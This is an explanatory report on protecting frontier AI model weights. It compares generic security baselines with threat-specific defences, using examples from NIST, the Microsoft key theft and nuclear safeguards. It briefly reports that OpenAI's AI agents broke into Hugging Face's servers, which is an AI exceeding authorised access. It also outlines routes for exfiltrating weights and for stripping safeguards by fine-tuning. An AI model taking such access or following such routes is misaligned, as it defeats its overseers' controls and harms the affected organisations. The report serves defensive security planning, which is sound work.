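# Security standards for frontier AI model weights and dangerous capabilities: threat-specific and generic programmes

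## Model weights, dangerous capabilities and two kinds of security programme

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, the developer's machines run the model over a huge number of examples and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, is a common starting point on the subject. It defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Together with the code that runs them, the weights reproduce what the model can do. A "frontier" model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and its weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but keep the weights to themselves.

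There are two broad ways to protect model weights. One applies the standard lists of security measures that governments and companies use for sensitive data. The other starts from a particular attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, and builds the defence around what that attacker can do.

### The file, and what a thief gains

Frontier developers mostly keep the size of their closed models secret, but file size is easy to calculate for any given number of weights. At a common precision, each weight is stored in two bytes, so a model with 65 billion weights, such as the largest version of Meta's LLaMA from 2023, takes up about 130 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A model with a trillion weights is about two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can move in roughly four and a half hours. A thief can also shrink the file first through quantisation, which stores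 each number with fewer digits. At four bits per weight, the two terabytes become half a terabyte, with some loss of quality.

A lab has to protect many copies of a frontier model's weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as effectively a single file somewhere in the lab, which is fair for the finished product but understates the defender's job. During training, many chips hold parts of the weights in memory, and the system saves full copies to storage at intervals so that a crash does not destroy the work. Researchers load copies for their experiments. Once the model has customers, every group of servers that answers them also needs a copy, often in several data centres and sometimes in buildings that belong to another company. A thief needs only one of these copies and can take it before the model has any customers.

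In some cases, though not all, stolen weights let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost, according to a RAND passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). *Certified Safe* goes further and treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, which seems too strong. The thief still needs working code and enough specialised hardware to run the model, and gets only the current model, without the data and methods that will produce the next one. These gaps may be small for a state with its own chips and engineers, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the possible loss at years of technological advantage.

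A developer whose weights are stolen also loses the ability to restrict how the model is used. Customers of a closed model reach it through a web page or an API (an application programming interface, which lets one piece of software send requests to another). The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor traffic, block requests or close accounts. A thief who runs the model on other machines avoids these controls. Some safeguards remain in the stolen weights, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, explained in its 2024 report on openly released models that bad actors can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of their own choosing. This typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.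 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise warn that stolen closed weights might carry none of the developer's mitigations. The developer also cannot recall stolen copies.

An incident from July 2026 shows a legitimate use of the same freedom. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files for the public. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an "open-weight" model, meaning one whose weights anybody may download. It ran the model on its own machines, and none of the attacker's data left its systems, according to a passage that readers quoted under Hugging Face's *Security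 incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had a legitimate reason to work without refusals or outside monitoring, but a thief who holds a closed model's weights can do so too.

### Weights, know-how and access

Weights are one of three things that a developer may want to protect, and people often run them together.

Know-how is the knowledge of how to make a model, including its design, the training methods and the many small discoveries about what works. It sits in people's heads and chat messages, and an intruder can steal much of it without touching a weight file. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that in early 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their work, apparently without reaching training data or algorithms. In practice, the boundary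 between know-how and weights is blurry. When two US senators questioned AI companies about Chinese espionage in April 2026, they asked who had privileged access to "weights or weight-adjacent assets", as quoted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

A dangerous capability is an ability of the model that could contribute to severe harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on biological weapons. Someone may need only an account to access one. In September 2026, CBS News reported that people had used Anthropic's model Claude, without stealing it, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that Anthropic had banned and reported the accounts. NTIA acknowledged that safeguards on closed models are also imperfect, since users can trick a model into giving forbidden answers ("jailbreaking") or sometimes fine-tune it through the developer's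 own API. A rival company can also acquire part of a model's ability by training its own model on the other's outputs, which is called distillation.

Theft of model weights and misuse through a customer account have few safeguards in common. Developers can screen customers to keep out those with bad intentions and lock down the machines that hold the weights to stop a spy on the staff, but neither measure addresses the other threat. Theft also removes every restriction on access, whereas after misuse through an account, the weights remain with the developer, who can close the account.

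### Two orders of work

A control is a single security measure, such as requiring two people to approve access to a file. Security standards list controls in catalogues. One of the best known is Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It contains over 1,000 controls in 20 families, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). No organisation needs all of them, so a security programme is largely a method for choosing which ones to use.

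In a generic programme, the organisation first rates how sensitive the data are, then takes the baseline, which is the set of controls the standard prescribes for that rating. It adjusts the baseline to its own circumstances and may add an overlay, a ready-made set of additions and changes for a particular technology or threat. Finally, an auditor checks that the controls are in place, and none of these steps requires anyone to name an attacker.

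In a threat-specific programme, the organisation first lists who might attack the asset and by what means. It then traces the routes each attacker could take to reach it, chooses controls to close each route, and pays people to test those controls by attacking.

Suppose a developer keeps the weights of its best model in one store, which 200 researchers use for their experiments. On the generic path, the security team rates the weights as highly confidential and therefore applies the strictest baseline. This requires personal accounts, a hardware key at login, encryption of the stored files, a log of every access and prompt removal of access for people who leave. The team removes rules that don't apply and adds an overlay for machine-learning clusters. An auditor samples the accounts and logs and finds them in order. All 200 researchers can still copy the weights, because their accounts permit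 it, and the log would record the copying but not prevent it. A strict auditor might ask whether all 200 need access, since catalogues generally limit access to what each job requires, but would find it hard to dispute that the researchers need it for their experiments.

Under the threat-specific approach, the team assumes that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the researchers and can also plant malicious software on laptops. The recruit could copy the weights file, or the software could do it in the recruit's absence. A job on the cluster could hide small portions of the weights among ordinary results, or a storage administrator could take a backup. Most experiments require running the model, but few require having the file. The team therefore lets researchers send jobs to the machines that hold the weights, requires two signatures for any export, and caps the amount of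 data that can leave. It then gives hired testers one researcher's laptop and password, and a month to get the weights out. If they succeed, the defence has failed, regardless of its documentation.

The threat-specific programme is probably better against this attacker, but it puts the 200 researchers under tight access restrictions every day, whether or not a spy exists. A programme designed around a foreign intelligence service may also overlook mundane failures that a baseline catches, such as a contractor's forgotten account or a backup that someone has put on a public server by mistake.

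### Real standards mix the two

Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sort the available methods into three groups. A functional approach identifies the activities any organisation must carry out, such as governance, access control and monitoring, and ties them to outcomes. A lifecycle approach assigns security work to each stage of building and running a system, with a preference for finding faults early. A threat-based approach compiles the techniques attackers use, drawing on real incidents and on research into what is possible.

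The functional approach most closely resembles a generic programme, although Ee and colleagues want it to serve outcomes and hope it will keep users from "checklist compliance". They consider the three approaches complementary and advise developers to start with the functional one, because it had the most developed guidance and because broad measures give some protection against unforeseen threats. They concede that it gives little help in ranking priorities or judging whether the controls cover the actual threats.

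The point about unforeseen threats also applies to weights, but the point about available guidance is dated. In 2023, MITRE ATLAS, the main public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had little detail on frontier models. A year later, RAND's study set out 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Ee and colleagues also count it as a limitation that threat-based methods deal only with adversaries. That is a fair criticism for AI risk in general, which includes accidents, but it hardly matters for theft, which always involves an adversary, though carelessness can cause a leak without one.

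Existing standards combine the two approaches. NIST's Special Publication 800-172 is aimed at sophisticated state attackers, but it is a list of requirements to add to what an organisation already does. RAND started with the attackers. It classed them by their means, estimated which of them could manage each kind of attack, and ended with five security levels, which a developer can adopt much as it would adopt a baseline. RAND credits the older frameworks with strong foundations, but says that developers and policymakers still need a shared language for threats and for what a given defence achieves. The two approaches may well lead to many of the same controls, but they differ over what justifies choosing a control and what counts as showing that it works.

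The disagreement can be tested by asking which attackers each approach stops, how much money and research time it takes, and how anyone would know. An audit certificate is not enough to fully answer any of these questions, because it shows that controls exist but not which attackers they would keep out. A simulated attack provides better evidence, but a failed one shows only that a particular team did not get in within the time it had. The ideal evidence would be a long record of real attempts to steal weights under both kinds of programme, with known causes and results.

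### The record of known thefts

No such record exists in public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant for approved researchers, officials and members of civil society, appeared as a torrent on the message board 4chan, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes how a model called "miqu-1-70b" appeared on Hugging Face and then on 4chan in early 2024. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that the copy was an old model, quantised and watermarked. The Mistral leak, and probably the LLaMA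 one, began with somebody who had permission to hold the file, so stronger defences against outsiders would not have helped. However, neither developer was guarding the file as one of its most valuable assets, which limits what the two cases can teach about protecting a closed frontier model.

Nothing published since December 2025 clearly changes the count. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper, who covered the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, wrote that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known. The leaks may explain why Alper wrote "few" rather than "none". In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published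 a joint report on Chinese AI models. One of its five findings concerns "capabilities extracted from American models", and none of the findings' headings mentions stolen weights. The July break-in at Hugging Face hit a company that hosts model files, but developers had already made most of those files freely available, so it is weak evidence about how well anyone guards a closed model.

The public record is consistent both with no theft of frontier weights so far and with a secret theft by a capable intelligence service, so it offers little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never notice the theft, and a developer that notices may keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it from newspapers the following year. The House report also has a classified annex.

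## What generic information-security programmes achieve and where they stop

SP 800-53 is a convenient example of a generic programme because NIST has published every step of its method for choosing security controls. US federal agencies must use the method for all systems except those that handle national-security information, for which they follow separate guidance. Any company may also adopt the method.

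### From a rating to a list of controls

Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, an organisation first rates the likely harm from three kinds of failure as low, moderate or high. Loss of confidentiality means that somebody sees data they should not, loss of integrity means that somebody alters the data, and loss of availability means that the people who need the data cannot get them. The highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system, because a breach of one kind usually affects the others.

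A developer would probably rate the confidentiality of its best model's weights as high, the rating NIST reserves for losses with severe or catastrophic effects. Integrity may also warrant a high rating, since an intruder who can alter the weights could plant hidden behaviour in the model. Availability matters less, because a lab that loses one copy can load another. The whole system is high-impact if any one of the three is rated high.

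The rating then determines which of three baselines applies. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party listing, has 149 controls and "enhancements" (additions that strengthen a control) for the low baseline and 370 for the high one. All three baselines require the organisation to manage user accounts, for example. The moderate one adds rules for disabling accounts and for logging out when inactive, and the high one adds monitoring for unusual account use.

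Because the highest rating determines which controls apply, the developer also gets the strictest availability controls, whether or not it needs them. NIST lets organisations downgrade controls that serve only one purpose. It lists 39 candidates that serve only availability, such as alternate storage sites, and 10 that serve only confidentiality. Most controls serve several purposes, so these counts do not mean that NIST neglects confidentiality. But some availability controls make weights easier to steal, such as an alternate storage site, which holds another copy of them.

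The organisation then tailors the controls, which can make a generic programme more specific. It may drop controls that do not apply, replace an impractical one with another of comparable strength, fill in the blanks that NIST leaves in many controls, and add controls from the rest of the catalogue. It may consider cost and schedule, but it must record a reason for every control it drops. Assessors then check whether the controls work as intended, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system. The organisation continues to monitor the system after that.

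NIST lists several conditions that its baselines do not address, including insider threats and "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded intruders, often working for a state, who may stay inside a network for months. An organisation that faces either will likely need more controls than the baseline contains, and a frontier developer has good reason to expect both. NIST has never claimed that adopting the high baseline unchanged and passing the assessment would stop a foreign intelligence service with a recruit on the developer's staff.

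The missing controls are often already in the catalogue. SP 800-53 has an enhancement called "Prevent Exfiltration" and another for dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action. Neither is in any of the three baselines, so a developer gets them only if someone on its staff thinks of the threat and adds them during tailoring. In the example of the 200 researchers, the security team could have found the same two-signature rule and the same limits on outgoing data in SP 800-53, but the rating procedure would not have prompted the team to look for them.

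### What an auditor signs

Private companies more often deal with ISO 27001 and SOC 2. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A company assesses its own risks, decides how to treat them, and compares its controls with a reference list to check for omissions. An accredited body audits this management system and issues a certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks. SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. An accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the company's controls meet a set of criteria, of which only the security criteria are compulsory. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they operated over a period of months.

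Under both schemes, the company sets the scope of the audit. A developer could obtain a legitimate certificate that covers the service its customers use but not the research cluster, which also holds copies of the weights. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore read its scope first.

The company also has a large say in which threats it plans for. ISO 27001 requires a risk assessment, but a developer that includes a foreign intelligence service in its assessment and chooses controls to match could hold the same certificate as one that considers nothing worse than lost laptops and ordinary criminals. Even a diligent auditor mainly checks that the company did what it set out to do, and the record of regulated industries suggests that not all auditors are diligent.

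### Baselines for AI developers

Since 2025, NIST has been working on overlays that would adapt SP 800-53 to AI, in a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) circulated in January. Its two use cases are software that forecasts when machines need maintenance and software that screens job applicants. NIST takes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, matches the attacks to controls, and adapts the controls to each use. Like a threat-specific method, this approach starts from attacks, but it does not account for how capable the attacker is.

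The outline lists "Prevent Exfiltration" among its example controls, so an overlay can add controls that the baselines omit. It also assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact rating and that the organisation has the moderate baseline in place. NIST plans to put that assumption in the overview volume for the whole series, so it would also apply to the overlay for AI developers. NIST has invited comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it. NIST should do so for frontier weights, because a theft that could contribute to catastrophic harm is high-impact on NIST's scale.

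The overlay for developers is still only a plan. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it, with the caveat "resources pending", as a mapping from SP 800-53 to the model components that matter most for security and to NIST's draft guidance on misuse. The project changed its name in October 2026 because an executive order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, includes model weights among the components that the overlays address, but it lists no draft newer than the January outline. NIST had planned to release the first two volumes for public comment by the end of June and, as of January, to finish the series in 2027. NIST will not require anyone to use the overlays. The SL5 standard, a separate effort from outside NIST, aims to fill the gap left by the missing developer overlay.

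The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, has set out a baseline in its brief *Foundational Security Practices*. The brief draws on member firms' publications and on discussions with their security experts. Most of the advice would suit any company with valuable data: giving each user and program the least access it needs, separating parts of the network, requiring phishing-resistant logins, hiring people to attack the system, and rehearsing the response to a breach. For minimum standards, the Forum points to existing lists such as the CIS Critical Security Controls, and it suggests that firms make use of their compliance with ISO 27001 or SOC 2.

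Some of the Forum's practices go further than NIST's baselines. It recommends that developers run a programme to detect insider threats, require two or more administrators to act together on security-critical tasks, and encrypt weights in storage, in backups and in transit. It also recommends licensing terms that extend security controls to whoever distributes the model, which is relevant to cases like Mistral's, where a customer's employee leaked the file.

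These practices would still leave large gaps against a state attacker. Encrypting stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk, but the machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a researcher with permission to read the file gets the decrypted version. The Forum sets no cap on how much data may leave the system and names no class of attacker that a developer should be able to stop. It calls its recommendations a starting point that may not apply to all firms in all situations, so it would be difficult for a developer to fail this baseline.

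### How much the basics achieve

The main argument for generic programmes is that many intrusions use ordinary techniques. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, grew out of this observation. Before the launch, a forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated attacks on several large organisations. It judged that a capable actor was behind each attack, but that the techniques were not cutting-edge and one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. The controls cover firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access and malware.

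This is a retrospective judgement about an unspecified number of cases, by the agency whose successor now promotes the scheme. It also covers only detected attacks, so the stealthiest intruders are the least likely to be included. Still, the point about capable actors is important, because a state that can get in through a known weakness has no reason to use a rare and expensive tool. Closing known weaknesses at least makes the attack harder.

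Cyber Essentials' designers had an attacker in mind, although the scheme looks like a pure checklist to the companies that use it. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes the threat model as an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. When outside experts proposed more controls, the designers considered whether each would make a tangible difference against that attacker and how much difficulty and expense it would add. They kept the original five. A small firm can therefore benefit from a threat model without building one, provided that its real attackers resemble the one the designers assumed.

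The best-known measurement of Cyber Essentials' effect comes from insurance claims. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech, reported that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it, and concluded that "we can now prove" that the scheme works. An earlier figure was 80% fewer claims. *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), by CyberSmart, which sells certification, traces that figure to the NCSC's 2023 annual review and says the comparison was with organisations that held the same insurance policy but no certificate.

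The 92% reduction in claims does not prove that certification prevents them. Holding the policy constant removes one difference between the groups, but firms were not randomly assigned to get certified. A firm that applies for a security certificate probably has more careful management than one that does not, and might have made fewer claims anyway. The government gives neither the number of claims nor the number of firms behind the 92%. If, hypothetically, 100 in every 10,000 uncertified firms claimed in a year, a 92% reduction would mean 8 in every 10,000 certified firms, and in a small sample a few claims could change the percentage substantially. Certification also often comes with free insurance, according to CyberSmart, and some firms may not claim because they forget they have it.

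A better test would offer free certification to a random half of a group of similar firms and then count intrusions in both halves. The reported difference is so large that certification probably gives sizeable protection against common attacks, but without such a test the size of the benefit is unclear. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, describes a stricter version of the certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, in which independent testers check the controls on a sample of the organisation's systems. Comparing claims between the two versions would help separate the effect of the controls from the effect of differences between firms that apply and firms that don't.

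Firms claim on insurance when they notice a loss, typically from fraud or extortion. A spy who copies a file undetected triggers no claim, so the claims data cannot show whether the five controls have any effect on espionage.

Two other arguments for broad controls do not depend on the insurance data. Broad controls give some protection against attackers nobody thought to list, as Ee and colleagues pointed out. They also let a customer or regulator ask several developers for the same baseline and see which lack parts of it, a comparison that would be much harder if each developer worked from its own threat model.

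### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

A security failure at Microsoft in 2023 illustrates what generic programmes miss. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, documented it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The intruders were a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese state.

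When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token that the mail server accepts in place of a password. The server checks that the token was signed with the identity system's secret key, so anyone else who has the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. Storm-0558 had obtained such a key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in the software that checked tokens, the key also worked on company and government accounts.

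In May and June 2023 the group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it paid for a premium log of mailbox access and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual activity in that log. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway.

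Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It later found no crash dump containing the key, but did not publicly correct the statement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

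Much of the report describes basic security measures that Microsoft lacked. Companies should replace, or "rotate", their signing keys regularly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft rotated its consumer keys by hand and infrequently, then stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage. It had intended to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It had no automatic alert for old keys, and it lacked the logs that might have revealed the theft. Also in 2021, Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through the compromised laptop of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft had failed to detect the compromise before connecting the laptop. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the loss of the key but has no direct evidence.

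On this reading, a generic programme would have been enough if Microsoft had carried it out. The Board states that with rotation, or an alert for ageing keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. Rotation would therefore have stopped this attack, but perhaps only delayed a similar one, because nobody knows how the group got the key and it might have been able to take a newer one the same way.

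The other reading is that Microsoft lacked a threat model for its identity system. Investigators have linked Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a campaign disclosed in 2010 that hit Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the theft of secrets from the security company RSA in 2011. Other cloud providers redesigned their systems with such attackers in mind, so that a thief could do much less with one stolen key. Google, for instance, began recording its tokens in a database wherever possible, so that it could reject a token it had never issued, even one with a valid signature. Amazon's login system derives signing keys that each authorise only a specific action.

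Compliance would not reliably have pushed Microsoft in the same direction. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the US government's existing requirements did not consistently mandate sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. For example, SP 800-53 includes a control on cryptographic keys in all three baselines, but lets the organisation define its own requirements for generating, storing and destroying them. A company could set weak requirements and still comply. The Board asked NIST to update SP 800-53, and asked other standards bodies to plan for advanced state attackers who target the identity systems of cloud providers.

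The threat-model explanation seems the stronger of the two, because it also explains why basic controls were missing. Microsoft knew that keys should rotate, but stopped rotating them because outages were visible and theft by a state seemed remote. Anyone who took Storm-0558 seriously as a threat to that key would have found this trade-off hard to accept. This is only one case, though, and the right priorities are easier to see in hindsight. The case also counts against a naive version of the threat-specific approach. Microsoft employs many people who track state hackers, and it had a file on this group, but that knowledge did not help until it reached the engineers who designed and maintained the identity system.

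The Cyber Safety Review Board combined the threat-specific and generic approaches, in effect proposing to turn one company's threat-specific defence into a baseline for all cloud providers. It asked them for baseline practices "informed by a rigorous threat model", and took those practices from what at least one major provider was already doing. This is a sensible but slow way to write a standard. About fourteen years passed between Aurora and the Board's request that NIST update SP 800-53.

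Developers of frontier models have fewer precedents to draw on and less room for error. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key once it knew of the theft, which almost immediately forced Storm-0558 back to phishing. A developer cannot recall stolen weights. The State Department also caught the group while it was using the key on mailboxes that the department monitored, but a developer has no such chance to detect a thief who runs a copied model elsewhere. No theft of frontier model weights has been publicly confirmed, so anyone writing a baseline for protecting them has to work out in advance how an attack would happen.

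## How physical materials are protected, and what changes when the asset can be copied

People who guard nuclear material have long planned for attacks that have not happened yet. They describe the attacker, set up barriers, alarms and guard forces to defeat that attacker, and test the defence with mock attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance on this method for its member states. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes and enforces the rules for civilian plants.

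Much of the method for protecting plutonium relies on it being a physical object. If someone steals a kilogram, the store is a kilogram short, and if the police find it, they can return it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing, and recovering the copy doesn't undo the theft.

### Categories of nuclear material

The IAEA's 2018 guide *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* sorts material into three categories according to how hard it would be to turn into a nuclear explosive. Plutonium outside spent fuel is in Category I at 2 kilograms or more, Category II between 500 grams and 2 kilograms, and Category III between 15 and 500 grams. Uranium enriched to 20% or more reaches Category I at 5 kilograms, while fresh uranium enriched to less than 10% never rises above Category III, whatever the quantity. Protection increases from a site with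 controlled access for Category III to a hardened room inside two further perimeters for Category I.

Up to this point the method resembles NIST's, in which a rating selects a baseline. The IAEA lets states choose between two approaches. In the prescriptive approach, the authorities write a list of measures, and the operator usually gets no information about the threat. In the performance-based approach, the operator receives a description of the attacker and must design a system to defeat it. Regulators can use generic lists where the stakes are lower, but for Category I material, whose theft could lead to a bomb, the IAEA wants the requirements to be based on a specific description of the attacker, even where the state otherwise prescribes measures.

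Even the category table contains an assumption about attackers. Spent fuel may drop by one category if it is so radioactive that anyone handling it would begin to suffer serious harm within an hour, which was originally expected to deter thieves. The IAEA now warns that some attackers are willing to die, and asks states to consider whether the lower category is still justified. A generic rating can therefore become outdated when attackers change, even if the asset stays the same. The radiation also fades, so old fuel may need stronger protection than fresh spent fuel.

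### The design basis threat

A site's design basis threat is a description of the attacker that the site must be able to defeat. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains it as the maximum severity of attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel. Designers use it as a target, and inspectors test the site against it.

The US version is partly public. *Purpose and scope*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), describes attackers who have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and carry automatic weapons with silencers. They may bring explosives, split into several groups and enter at several points. Someone on the staff may give them information, switch off alarms or join the fighting. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, an insider acting without outside help, and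 a cyber attack. The NRC keeps separate descriptions for sabotage and theft, although the two are almost identical.

The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that set most of the current wording, leaves these details to restricted documents that operators with clearance can read. The agency can update those documents after its regular threat reviews without rewriting the regulation. The public can learn roughly what plants must withstand, without the details that would help an attacker plan.

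A design basis threat reflects intelligence about possible attackers, but it also divides the work of protection between the operator and the state. The NRC defined the threat as one against which private guards "should reasonably have to defend". Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for about as many attackers as the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that one official report had counted four separate hijackings, though it acknowledged that the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. It also considered attacks by aircraft, but when it proposed the rule, it held that airport and airline security were the better protection.

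That division would suit AI poorly if regulators copied it unchanged. A separate NRC rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, excuses applicants for reactor licences from taking measures specifically against attacks by an enemy of the country, including a foreign government. Presumably the armed forces deal with those. For frontier weights, a foreign intelligence service is one of the main attackers, and it can work through a recruited employee or a distant computer without confronting the armed forces. The developer therefore can't leave defence against it to the state, though it may well need the state's help.

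### Detection, delay and response

After describing the attacker, the designer has to ensure that guards can arrive in time. Suppose thieves break through a fence, set off an alarm, and need another 12 minutes to get through the remaining barriers and complete the theft. If the guards need 8 minutes from the alarm to check its cause, reach the thieves and stop them, they prevent the theft with 4 minutes to spare.

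Suppose the operator builds a stronger fence that takes ten extra minutes to cut, but the alarm still sounds only when the thieves get through. The margin remains 4 minutes, because nobody is responding while they cut. If the operator also puts a sensor on the outside of the new fence, the ten minutes count and the margin rises to 14. The IAEA says delay before detection is "of no value" to the response, although a strong fence may still discourage people from trying.

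Checking the alarm takes time too. The IAEA treats detection as complete only when someone has established what caused the alarm. If the staff spend five extra minutes working out whether a fox or a burglar set it off, the response takes 13 minutes and the thieves get away.

Sensors also miss things, so designers work with probabilities. Suppose a fence sensor catches 80% of intruders with 12 minutes of barriers still ahead of them, a door sensor catches 90% with 9 minutes left, and a vault sensor catches 99% with 3 minutes left. If guards take 8 minutes to respond, the vault sensor gives its warning too late to help. If the fence and door sensors fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.2 × 0.1), or 98%. If the response slows to 10 minutes, the door sensor's warning also comes too late, and the thieves' chance of avoiding timely detection rises from 2% to 20%.

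Evaluators repeat this exercise for every credible route to the target, since a capable attacker will look for the weakest one. The method suits attacks by outsiders who break in and leave, but is much less suitable for attacks by employees, who can open the doors with their own passes and spread the work over weeks. The IAEA accepts that a timeline may only be useful against an insider who acts in one continuous sequence. Sites also rely on counting the material to guard against patient insiders.

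### Material accounting

An accounting system tracks how much material a site has, its type and its location. Staff add arrivals to the previous stock, subtract removals and compare the result with what they measure. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and weight and radiation sensors can reveal movement between stocktakes. The IAEA recommends that different people or groups hold the material, keep the accounts and run physical protection, so that a thief cannot easily hide a loss by altering the accounts.

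An employee who smuggled out 50 grams of plutonium a week would have 2 kilograms after 40 weeks, which is enough for Category I. The guards might miss each theft, but a monthly inventory should find about 200 grams missing if the measurements are precise enough. That would be too late to prevent the first few thefts but early enough to stop the thief from collecting a dangerous amount.

The accounts also help with recovery. After an alarm, the operator takes an emergency inventory to find out what is missing, tells the authorities, and searches the site and possibly its surroundings. The IAEA expects sites to practise this with the government bodies that would join the search. The operator secures any recovered material and returns it to an approved facility.

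### Mock attacks

The NRC has staged mock attacks at US nuclear power plants since 1991, and its 2024 *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains how they work. Inspectors study the plant's plans and earlier results, then design a commando-style raid aimed at possible weaknesses. A trained team plays the attackers and tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. One group of guards defends against them while another maintains the plant's real security. The operator knows about the exercise in advance, mainly for safety reasons, so it has some time to prepare.

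Before 2001, the mock attackers in security exercises at US nuclear power plants often came from the plant's own guards, other operators or the police, and their quality varied. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later introduced a team trained to its standards. A 2005 law requires an exercise at each plant at least once every three years.

Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that mock attackers had tested 57 plants by 1998 and succeeded at 27, although the operators had strengthened their security beforehand. He puts the current failure rate at about 5 to 10% of plants a year. The assumed attackers became tougher after 2001, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The raids also simulated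 sabotage rather than theft. All 57 plants were licensed and operating, but the paperwork required of them had not shown that nearly half would fail against a team of attackers.

In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency will stop running its own exercises after the current three-year cycle and instead observe those run by operators. Staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028. In the meantime, operators will have a larger part in writing the scenarios. The NRC (2026) defends this as a better use of resources and keeps the power to review and approve the scenarios. Lyman objects that an operator can bias its own test in its favour. The objection seems right on the available evidence, because if more plants pass after the change, outsiders won't know whether the defence has improved or the attack has become easier.

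### What copying breaks

Material accounting is the first safeguard to fail when the asset is a file, because it detects theft by finding that material is missing, and copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer should still count its authorised copies of the weights, since it cannot guard a backup that everyone has forgotten. But the count will not reveal whether someone has stolen a copy.

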